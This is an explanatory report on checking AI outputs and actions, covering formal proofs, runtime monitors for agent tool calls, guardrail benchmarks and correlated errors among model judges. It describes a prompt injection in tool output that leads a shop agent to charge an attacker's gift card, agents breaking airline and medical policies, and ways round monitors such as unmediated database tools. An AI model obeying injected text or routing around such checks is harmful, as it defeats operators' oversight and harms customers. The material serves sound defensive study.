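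An operator who wants to enforce a rule may not need an exact translation of it. Acar and Goldweber (2026) point out in *Safe Autoformalization* that a formula is safe to enforce if it is at least as strict as the intended rule. A formula that rules out every refund once the aircraft has left is therefore safe on either reading of "flown", though it may deny refunds to passengers who never boarded.

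In their method, a language model writes several candidate formulas and a solver sorts them by strictness. Starting from the strictest, a model then judges whether the extra cases that each next looser formula would admit still comply with the intended rule. Only a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through, because a mistaken "no" leaves the rule stricter than it needs to be.

Acar and Goldweber, who work at Amazon, tried this on 20 security rules for the company's cloud services, and experts found none of the chosen formulas too loose. Choosing by majority vote gave a formula that was too loose in five of the 20 cases, and so did asking the same model about each whole formula separately. This suggests that the small steps matter more than the model. Among 152 further rules, the researchers found at least three formulas that were too loose. Their proof of safety assumes that every "yes"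 is right, so the model must have wrongly answered "yes" in those cases.

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies translation and proof to computer programs. It calls the result "formal program reasoning" rather than end-to-end verification because nobody has formally confirmed all the translations.

### Reports that only partly fit into logic

Most professional documents contain a few items that a rule can check and a lot of prose. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) presents HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German court-sworn expert write one such type of document, reports on damaged medical devices.

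A logic check runs before the model writes anything. One rule requires the device's category, plus either its type and serial number or a description of the damage and the party concerned. If the input does not meet this rule, the model does not run. In tests, this check caught every missing requirement.

After the model writes a section, HAIMEDA compares it with the source material by other means. The researchers added invented details to some texts and removed important details from others, with 100 test runs for each method.

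| Content | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers, identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Comparing two dates is exact, so 83 per cent is low, probably because the program first has to recognise the date in running text and its patterns do not cover every way of writing one. HAIMEDA, much like Amazon's service, is thus limited by how well it converts text into something a rule can compare.

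The system scores how similar a whole statement is to the source, using both shared words and numerical representations of meaning, but does not try to prove the statement. "The pump failed during use" and "The pump failed before use" are very similar, yet an insurer may pay for only one of these failures.

The expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it, and needed 30 per cent less time with it. He spent half as long writing, but his final review took twice as long, so some of the checking had moved to him. Six reports by one person cannot show whether others would save as much time. Sigloch and Benzmüller measured detection rates for each method, but did not remove components one at a time to see how much each adds to the system.

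### Proofs that a computer has checked

This kind of checking works best in mathematics. Mathematicians who want certainty can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unlike a solver, which searches for its own answer, a proof assistant mainly checks a proof that somebody else supplies. The best known is Lean, which *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses outside mathematics to check whether an agent's tool call is permitted. Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final check, is small enough for people to examine closely.

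It makes no difference to the kernel who wrote the proof. Take the halving-and-tripling procedure, which nobody has proved always reaches 1. Somebody who has defined one round of it as "step" can state the conjecture in Lean in a single line:

∀ n : ℕ, n > 0 → ∃ k, step^[k] n = 1

This means that for every natural number n above zero, the procedure reaches 1 after some number of rounds, k. If an opaque model produced a million-line proof of this and Lean accepted it, mathematicians would need to read the line above and the definition of "step", but they would not have to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

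They would have to read that line carefully, though. If the writer forgets "n > 0", the statement also covers zero, which stays zero however often it is halved. A model could then use zero to disprove the statement, and Lean would accept the proof because it is valid for the statement as written. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, lists two other things to look for. A file may add its own axioms, which amounts to assuming what it should prove, or it may contain the word "sorry", which Lean users write to mark a gap in a proof. Software can find both of these, but a human reader has to judge whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind.

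On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. The rest depend on human readers. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof assistant such as Lean catches this kind of error, which a tired referee may miss.

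Human checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, thought seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. A later article, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), says he worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

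In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. An independent team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code reflects a solution. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

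If Hansen is right, the problem is solved, but Lean checked a different argument from the one in the paper. So a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the paper cannot rely on Lean's check to show that the lemma is correct.

The airline has less time to check its formulas than the mathematicians do. A theorem stays the same, and a dozen specialists can spend a week on its formal statement. The airline's assistant makes new claims in every letter, and no one has time to read the formulas, so a model writes them and other models check them. Systems that check arguments by translating them can also reject good ones. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a teaching system that translates students' arguments into Lean. In tests, the system reported an error in 11 of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct.

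A proof can also be valid without explaining anything. Mathematicians believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper is technically correct, but James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

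## Enforcing rules on an agent's actions

The hard part of the airline's logic checks was turning sentences into formulas. Tool calls largely avoid this problem because their format is fixed, so a program can compare them with a rule directly. Somebody still has to write the rule, but only once, and staff can read and correct it before the assistant deals with any customer.

### One cancellation, step by step

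Take the request of 9 May, in which the model tried to cancel the ticket of a passenger who said she had been ill. The software that runs the agent sends this request to the monitor instead of the booking system. The monitor takes the tool name and the ticket number from the request and looks the ticket up in the airline's database, which gives the passenger as the owner and lists the flight as flown. It then evaluates the rule for this tool:

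allow cancel_ticket(t) only if owner(t) = logged-in customer and status(t) ≠ flown

The second condition fails, so the monitor blocks the request and returns a reason, such as "Flight already flown: no cancellation". If the flight had not yet departed, the monitor would have passed the request on and recorded the outcome. The reason becomes part of the model's input, and the model then generates its letter to the passenger.

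Her illness plays no part in the decision, because the monitor never reads the conversation. No wording she chose could have changed the result.

This depends on where the monitor gets its facts. *LEANGUARD*, which uses the proof assistant Lean to check tool calls, takes them from the operator's records and never from text that the agent has read. In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction for a shop's agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. Without a monitor, the agent follows the instruction. LEANGUARD blocks the charge because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on her account. It would block the charge even if the hidden text included a false claim that she had agreed.

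A similar-looking check can be weaker if the model supplies the information being checked. Hong and colleagues added an ownership check to the cancellation tool in *τ²-Bench*, using an extra field for the customer's number that the model fills in. A model that had looked up a stranger's ticket could copy the owner's number from it and pass the check. An airline would do better to take the number from the login session.

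The monitor also needs a policy for missing facts. If the database does not respond, LEANGUARD blocks the call, an approach known as failing closed. An agent that retries a refund request after a timeout could issue the refund twice, since the first request may have gone through. LEANGUARD therefore records each approved call before sending it. If the rules allow a refund only once, it blocks further attempts while the outcome of the first is unknown.

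### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a system's steps and stop the system before a bad one. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, if a run breaks a safety property, it does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can make the run acceptable again.

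He argues that a monitor observes only the present run, so the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks by itself. The monitor cannot observe future steps, so it cannot allow a violation on the grounds that a later step might correct it. And if it stops a run, it must do so at a definite step.

"Never refund a flown flight" is a safety property, but "Whenever the assistant cancels a ticket to rebook a passenger, it books a new one" is not, because the new booking may still come after the cancellation. A monitor that can only refuse steps cannot make that booking happen, and if it refuses every such cancellation, nobody can rebook. The airline could instead give the assistant a single tool that makes both changes or neither. A monitor that can insert steps can enforce more rules than Schneider's, but somebody has to decide which steps it should insert.

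A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Answer every complaint within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the violation is complete as soon as the time runs out. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) points out that a monitor can observe a clock but can't stop it, so it can't enforce this rule. The paper distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and shows that a policy is enforceable only if the monitor can prevent the step that completes a violation. A monitor can therefore enforce a ban on refunds for 24 hours after a password change, since the forbidden step is the refund.

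Schneider also found that monitors can be combined. If one enforces the rule on flown flights and another enforces a limit on refunds, the two together enforce both rules. A monitor that is made stricter still stops every violation it stopped before.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that an exact monitor, which blocks every forbidden action sequence and no permitted ones, exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable. A set is decidable if a single program can correctly determine in finite time whether any given item belongs to it.

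To prove the theorem, suppose first that a program can decide whether a sequence of actions is forbidden. A monitor can then run it on the actions so far plus the proposed one, and block the proposed action if the resulting sequence is forbidden. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can decide whether a sequence is forbidden by feeding it to the monitor one action at a time, because the monitor will block some action if the sequence is forbidden and none if it is permitted. Basin and colleagues had already noted that an enforceable rule must be decidable. The theorem adds that, for rules of this kind, decidability is also sufficient.

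Most business rules pass this test easily. A guard can check the rule on flown flights by reading one database field. The rule "never hand over a program that would, if run, delete a booking" is undecidable, because no guard can determine this for every possible program from its text. The operator can instead run the program under the monitor and block any attempt to delete a booking.

### Keeping every action in view

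Amer and colleagues set three conditions for the simplest case, a list of forbidden actions. Someone must have named the harmful actions, and the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one.

The airline could easily break the second condition without noticing. Suppose a developer gives the assistant a general database query tool so that it can answer unusual questions. If that tool can also write to the database, the model can mark a flown ticket as refunded without calling "cancel_ticket", the tool the rule covers. Security engineers call the remedy complete mediation, which means every access to a protected resource passes through a check.

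Rules are hard to enforce on general tools because the monitor must determine what a call would do before it can apply a rule. LEANGUARD refuses any call whose effect it cannot determine. In one set of tests, it stopped 5,792 such calls, and nearly half were general shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system.

Leaving such tools out is easier. The principle of least privilege, which Schneider takes from work published in 1975, holds that each part of a system should have only the access it needs for its task. An assistant that only answers questions about baggage does not need a cancellation tool. Without one, it cannot make a wrong cancellation and needs no rule about cancellations.

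### Which requirements software can enforce

Hong and colleagues examined how much of what people want from agents can be enforced this way. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent security and safety. Of these, 61 per cent gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and 24 per cent gave only goals with undefined terms, such as "unsafe" or "private". Seven benchmarks, or 9 per cent, stated rules precise enough to check, and the researchers could not classify the other five.

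A benchmark that states no rules still scores agents against implicit expectations. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, though it is never told that safety comes before the user's instructions. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the rules behind another benchmark found two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. The agent was supposed to answer one and reject the other as a breach of privacy, so no rule could satisfy both.

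The researchers then examined three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs. The airline tasks of τ²-Bench and the in-car voice assistant of CAR-bench came with written policies. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, had none, so the researchers had language models write one. They judged that software could enforce 93 (74 per cent) of the 126 requirements that concerned the agent's behaviour, using six kinds of guardrail.

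| Guardrail | Example for an airline |
|---|---|
| API validation (a check before a tool runs) | Before a cancellation, compare the ticket's owner with the customer |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic (rules about order) | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data away from the agent |
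| User confirmation | Have software, and not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary that the model did not write |

Simple checks were enough for 95 per cent of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or information-flow control. API validation alone covered 81 per cent of the enforceable requirements in *τ²-Bench*.

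The 74 per cent is an average over rather different policies. Software could enforce 59 of 69 requirements (86 per cent) in the two policies written by people, but 34 of 57 (60 per cent) in the one written by models. The researchers also chose from the few benchmarks that already stated checkable rules, so there is no reason to expect the same share in a benchmark whose only instruction is to avoid anything unsafe.

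### Violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues tested whether the guardrails mattered by running agents on all three benchmarks with and without them. The prompt included the full policy in every run. In the runs without guardrails, the same checking code recorded violations but did not block them.

| Test | Model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | With guardrails | p |
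|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench*, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| *τ²-Bench*, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | <0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, 300 tasks, specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | <0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, 300 tasks, generic tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |
| MedAgentBench, 50 attacks, specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – | – |
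| MedAgentBench, 50 attacks, generic tools | GPT-5 | 78% | – | – | – |

Without guardrails, between 20 and 78 per cent of runs broke at least one rule that software could have enforced. With guardrails, the figure was zero in every test. That result was guaranteed, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the guardrails enforce, and a guardrail rejects every call that breaks its rule. The count excludes the 33 requirements they judged unenforceable and ten of the medical rules, which they lacked the expertise to write. An agent could therefore invent a baggage allowance in a run with no recorded violations.

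CAR-bench's broader score measures how well an agent follows the whole policy, and it depends partly on a language model's judgement. The guardrails raised this score from 0.83 to 0.97, but some violations remained.

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large in completed tasks if the guardrails had no effect. On that evidence, task success clearly improved on CAR-bench and on MedAgentBench with specific tools. The other differences could be chance. On *τ²-Bench*, for example, GPT-5 completed 35 tasks instead of 34. The results give little support to the common worry that guardrails stop agents from completing tasks, but tests of 50 tasks could miss a moderate loss.

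The two versions of the medical test are also relevant to least privilege. In one, the agent had two generic tools for sending requests to the records system, and in the other it had eight tools with specific purposes. With the specific tools, violations fell from 39 to 23 per cent of runs without a guardrail, and from 78 to 62 per cent under attack. The agent also completed fewer tasks, 59 per cent instead of 64.

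### The requirements left over

Hong and colleagues sorted the unenforceable requirements into four kinds. Some concern manner, such as a neutral tone. Others forbid the agent to make things up. A third group prescribes a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest depend on common sense. For example, applying a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it requires deciding whether "this has cost me a day's holiday" is a request.

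An operator can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that software can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can check that perfectly, but a passenger who writes "I'd like to be compensated for this" would get nothing until she replied with only that word. The procedural rule loses less when rewritten, since an operator can split the work between two agents and start the second only after the first has collected the customer's details. For requirements that nobody can sensibly rewrite, the researchers recommend model judges, which only estimate whether the agent complied.

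### A monitor with a proof

The code that evaluates the rules may contain mistakes. A monitor might evaluate the condition "the customer confirmed within the last ten minutes" correctly in every test and still fail when two confirmations arrive out of order. *LEANGUARD* addresses this by writing both the rules and the program that evaluates them in Lean.

A policy has three kinds of rule. A permit allows a class of action, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. The monitor allows a call only if

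(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid applies) and (no check fails with an error)

Rules can refer to earlier events with three operators. PREVIOUS is true if something held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE if it happened at some earlier point, and SINCE if one condition has held continuously since another event. For example, a rule might use ONCE to require that the agent has looked up a booking before changing it.

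The researchers defined what such formulas mean in a separate Lean library for temporal logic. They proved that, for every possible history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula under that definition. They extended the proof to the complete decision, so whenever LEANGUARD allows a call, the call satisfies the written policy. Lean checks these proofs once, when the operator builds the policy, rather than for each call.

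The theorem covers whether the monitor's decisions match the written policy, not whether the policy is right. For *τ²-Bench*, a language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's English text and people corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules in 583 lines. No proof would detect a rule they left out. The guarantee also assumes that the software connecting the monitor to the database reports the facts correctly, and that every consequential call passes through the monitor.

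Recording consent was a weak spot. Customers usually agree in ordinary conversation, and their agreement has to be turned into a record that a rule can check. In the experiments, a separate call to a language model did this in place of a confirmation screen. The researchers later found mistakes in some of these records, including an approval that omitted the limit the customer had set on a payment, so LEANGUARD had correctly applied its rule to false information.

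They tested the system on 278 airline, retail and telecoms tasks with five fairly small models. Without a monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2 per cent). With the monitor they carried out none, a result again guaranteed by its design. Hong and colleagues found a much higher rate with GPT-5, 20 per cent, but they counted every attempted violation. The LEANGUARD figure includes only calls that went through and changed something, and it omits missing consent, which the researchers could not check afterwards. The lower figure is more useful to an operator estimating losses, although it is a minimum.

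In the same tests, explaining refusals seemed to help agents a little, but it didn't raise their success above that of unguarded agents. Hong and colleagues had suggested that their agents completed more tasks because the error messages steered them towards a permitted alternative. LEANGUARD's agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without a monitor, 68.9 per cent when it refused calls without explanation, and 70.9 per cent when it named the broken rule and added a hint. Only the drop from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent is statistically significant. Agents supplied what was missing and then carried out the action in 9.1 per cent of cases when the refusal was explained, compared with 5.5 per cent when it wasn't.

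LEANGUARD can also look for a permitted alternative itself. When the researchers replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in a call, it found a permitted value and proved it acceptable in 88 of them, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions during the tests.

### The price of refusing most actions

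On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, and of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. The share of legitimate tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because the researchers had configured the monitor to let agents read records but not change them. In travel, finance and law, agents completed no legitimate tasks, so much of the protection in those fields came from blocking almost everything the agents could do.

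The telecoms tasks are a fairer test because the legitimate ones rarely involve changing a record. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 per cent. An airline assistant needs permission to change records in order to cancel tickets, and we don't yet know how well LEANGUARD would resist attacks on an assistant with that permission.

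### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A monitor that checks each step separately can miss harm caused by a series of permitted steps. Suppose the airline lets its assistant issue vouchers of up to $100. A monitor that checks only the current request would approve 30 of them for the same passenger.

However, a rule can take earlier steps into account. Schneider gives the example of a program that must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one that allows every action and, once the program reads a file, moves to one that blocks sending. For the vouchers, a monitor would keep a running total for each passenger and block any request that takes the total above $100. The theorem by Amer and colleagues covers such rules because it concerns sequences of actions.

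The objection identifies a practical weakness, though it does not show that monitors are confined to single steps. A rule can block a harmful combination of actions only if somebody has thought of that combination. The reviewed policy for *τ²-Bench* lacked a limit on the total mobile data an agent could add to a customer's account, and the researchers noticed only when they went through runs that a model judge had flagged. Every call in those runs had satisfied the formal policy. Rules against combinations of actions were rare in the study by Hong and colleagues, but this is only weak evidence that operators can do without them, because those policies contain only what their writers had foreseen.

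The monitor must also group the right events together. LEANGUARD can apply a rule to all events that share a customer, a conversation or a resource such as an order. A passenger can get around a voucher limit set per conversation by starting a new chat, or one set per customer by opening a second account. A limit across all accounts would stop her, but it would also stop other passengers once she had used it up.

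### Following information through the system

Under the ban on sending after reading, an assistant that has looked at a passenger list can no longer email anyone, even about the weather in Boston. Information-flow control aims to be more selective by attaching labels to data, such as "only for the passenger on ticket 407122". Any result computed from several pieces of data carries the restrictions of all of them. Before the assistant sends an email, the monitor checks whether the labels on the text allow the recipient to receive it.

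With conventional software, the system can follow a value from one variable to the next. This is harder with a language model because anything in its input may influence anything in its output. The cautious approach is to give each output every label found in the input. If the model has seen two passengers' bookings, the monitor has to block an email to either of them, even if the email mentions only the recipient's own flight. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping other passengers' records out of the model's input.

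Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source. Hong and colleagues mention two systems, FIDES and CaMeL, that draw on these ideas for agents. FIDES tracks both confidentiality and trustworthiness. CaMeL separates the agent's sequence of steps from the data it handles, to prevent text in a customer's attachment, for example, from taking control of the agent.

A monitor of Schneider's kind cannot exactly enforce a rule against information flow. Suppose a stranger asks whether Mr Ortega is on tonight's flight. The assistant replies "I can't discuss that" if he is, and "No" if he isn't. The refusal contains no passenger data, but it reveals that he is on the flight. Detecting this requires comparing the reply with the one the assistant would have given if Mr Ortega were not on the flight, and a monitor has access only to the reply that was sent. Monitors can only enforce a stricter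 rule, such as a ban on any answer produced after the assistant has looked at the passenger list.

Replies like this one also cause harm without any forbidden tool call. In the DTap tests, LEANGUARD did not allow a call that changed a record in any of the 289 attacks that succeeded against it. The harm came from what the agents wrote, such as a wrong bill amount, a false statement of company policy or a request for a customer's card details under a pretext. For customer-service and travel attacks that researchers judged on the reply alone, LEANGUARD lowered the success rate only from 41.0 to 30.2 per cent.

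## Classifiers, model judges and the measurement of residual risk

Operators use learned validators, which are models trained or instructed to recognise bad text, to catch harmful statements that fixed rules miss. These validators make mistakes, and operators have to estimate how many before they can quantify the residual risk.

### Scores, thresholds and rubrics

A classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 for each text. Its developers train it on labelled examples so that harmful texts tend to score higher than harmless ones. The operator then chooses a threshold, and the software blocks every text that scores above it.

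Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to recognise harmful messages and tested them on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. At a threshold of 0.48, the classifier built on BERT, an older language model, caught 86 of the toxic texts and wrongly flagged 6 of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 caught all 100 toxic texts but also flagged 59 harmless ones. No threshold could separate the two groups completely, because some harmless texts scored higher than some toxic ones.

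A model judge is a language model given a text and instructions for assessing it. The airline could ask a judge "Does this letter promise anything that the refund policy does not provide?" about each outgoing letter, and hold back any letter for which the answer is yes. Writing these instructions takes far less work than training a classifier, and staff can change them in a minute.

A judge can also compare a text with source documents. Small models called entailment models do only this, estimating whether a document supports a claim. Given the airline's refund policy and a sentence offering a voucher under its "medical policy", an entailment model should find no support. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, checked claims in short biographies against Wikipedia pages and found that entailment models did at least as well as large language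 models asked to rate each claim, with a small fraction of the computation.

Error rates vary widely between validators, partly because their developers define harm differently. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, the moderation models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed 34.5 per cent and 50.2 per cent of harmful items respectively. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were items it was not meant to catch. General-purpose language models erred the other way, wrongly flagging 32.9 per cent of harmless items on average. Routine letters about flights are probably easier to judge than the benchmark items.

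*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measures agreement between three guard models using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard had only 0.34 with one and 0.30 with the other. Llama Guard's categories may explain much of what it alone flagged. Of its flags on sentences that a set of simpler filters had passed, 69 per cent concerned intellectual property or privacy, which those filters do not cover. An operator who installs a ready-made guard therefore also adopts someone else's definition of what should be flagged.

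Some validators also lack the context they need. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures of language-model applications, describes a test of ten moderation systems, some of which could process only one message at a time. Those systems cannot judge a reply like "Yes, that's covered", because the question is in an earlier message.

### A million letters

Suppose the airline's assistant writes a million letters, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful. A classifier detects 95 per cent of the harmful letters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

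| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are right. The false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to a thousand times as many letters. If h is the share of harmful letters, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

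share of alarms that are right = h·d / (h·d + (1 − h)·f)

On a test set in which half the letters are harmful, 99 per cent of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but the airline's staff would still find that more than nine alarms in ten were false. At two minutes per letter, reading all the flagged letters would take them about 365 hours. If they grow tired and approve letters unread, some of the 950 harmful ones among them will also go out. The airline could have the software block every flagged letter without review, but that would keep good answers from nearly 10,000 passengers.

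To calculate the residual risk, the airline needs to know that 50 harmful letters got through. Someone has to find them by reading letters that the classifier passed, and only about one in 20,000 of these is harmful. A random sample of 10,000 passed letters would contain no harmful ones 60 per cent of the time.

### Validators that share blind spots

One remedy is to add a model judge and send only the letters that both validators pass. Suppose the judge also detects 95 per cent of harmful letters. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, it misses 5 per cent of the 50 harmful letters that the classifier missed, so 2.5 get through on average. If it always misses 25 of those 50, and occasionally another, about 26 get through. Testing each validator separately would not reveal this tenfold difference, because each detects 95 per cent of harmful letters in both cases. The judge also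 adds false alarms, bringing the total to as many as about 20,000.

The general formula uses the correlation ρ between the two validators' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both miss exactly the same letters. If each misses a share m of the harmful letters, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

Repeating half the misses corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. When m is small, even a weak correlation makes the second term larger than the first. With m at 0.05 and a correlation of 0.2, 12 harmful letters get through, compared with 2.5 at zero correlation.

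Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

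A majority vote among models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

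Three studies directly measured the correlation between model judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. All three converted the correlation into an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. The last column below shows the result of applying each correlation to the airline's pair of validators.

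| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Harmful letters that both validators would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | all | 2.5 |
| 10 judges from small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 9 models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 29 |

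The last column is only a rough guide because the studies counted errors of every kind and used tasks where the judges were wrong much more often than 5 per cent of the time.

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may not be real, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The models may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority reading. He estimates that differences in difficulty explain only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall.

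Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of the general test pairs, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google.

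Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were also much less accurate. A panel that mixed both kinds was right on 91.5 per cent of the general pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. On safety pairs the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 against 68.0 per cent. Operators would have to test a panel on their own texts to know whether mixing helps. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a vote will be. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, while Kohli's did no better than its best member.

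A validator that uses different information might make errors that are more independent. A program that compares the amounts in a letter with the booking database will miss false claims about policy, but there is no reason to expect it to misread the same sentences as a language model. The studies above compared language models only with one another, so they don't show how large this advantage is.

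Shared errors also distort the measurement of residual risk. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. If the airline uses its judge to count the classifier's 50 misses, and the judge repeats half of them, it will find only about 24. It may also flag nearly 10,000 harmless letters, which staff would have to read to find the 24. Hossain and colleagues suggest labelling a small set of trusted examples by hand and using it to measure both accuracy and shared errors.

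Counting votes on the same example as separate evidence causes another error. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, this made one system look significantly better than another when a test that counted each example once found no significant difference.

### Removing doubtful claims

A detection rate describes past performance, whereas conformal filtering guarantees, with a stated probability, that the next answer will be correct. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes removing claims from an answer until all those that remain are correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the operator will tolerate. If the airline sets α at 0.1, that probability is at least 0.9.

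1. Staff collect 99 typical questions from passengers, and the assistant answers each one.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and staff mark every claim true or false.
3. A scoring program rates each claim. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's methods has the model write five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
4. For each answer, the program records the score of the highest-rated false claim, or the lowest possible score if every claim is true. Removing all claims up to that score would leave only true ones.
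5. The program sorts the 99 recorded scores from low to high and takes the 90th as its threshold. With n answers, it takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
6. In each new letter, the software removes every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and a language model joins up the rest.

This works because the new letter also has a highest-rated false claim, though its score is unknown. If the letter comes from the same source as the 99 calibration answers, that score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

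The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning the 99 answers and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. It assumes nothing about how the language model works. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the filter would then have to delete nearly everything.

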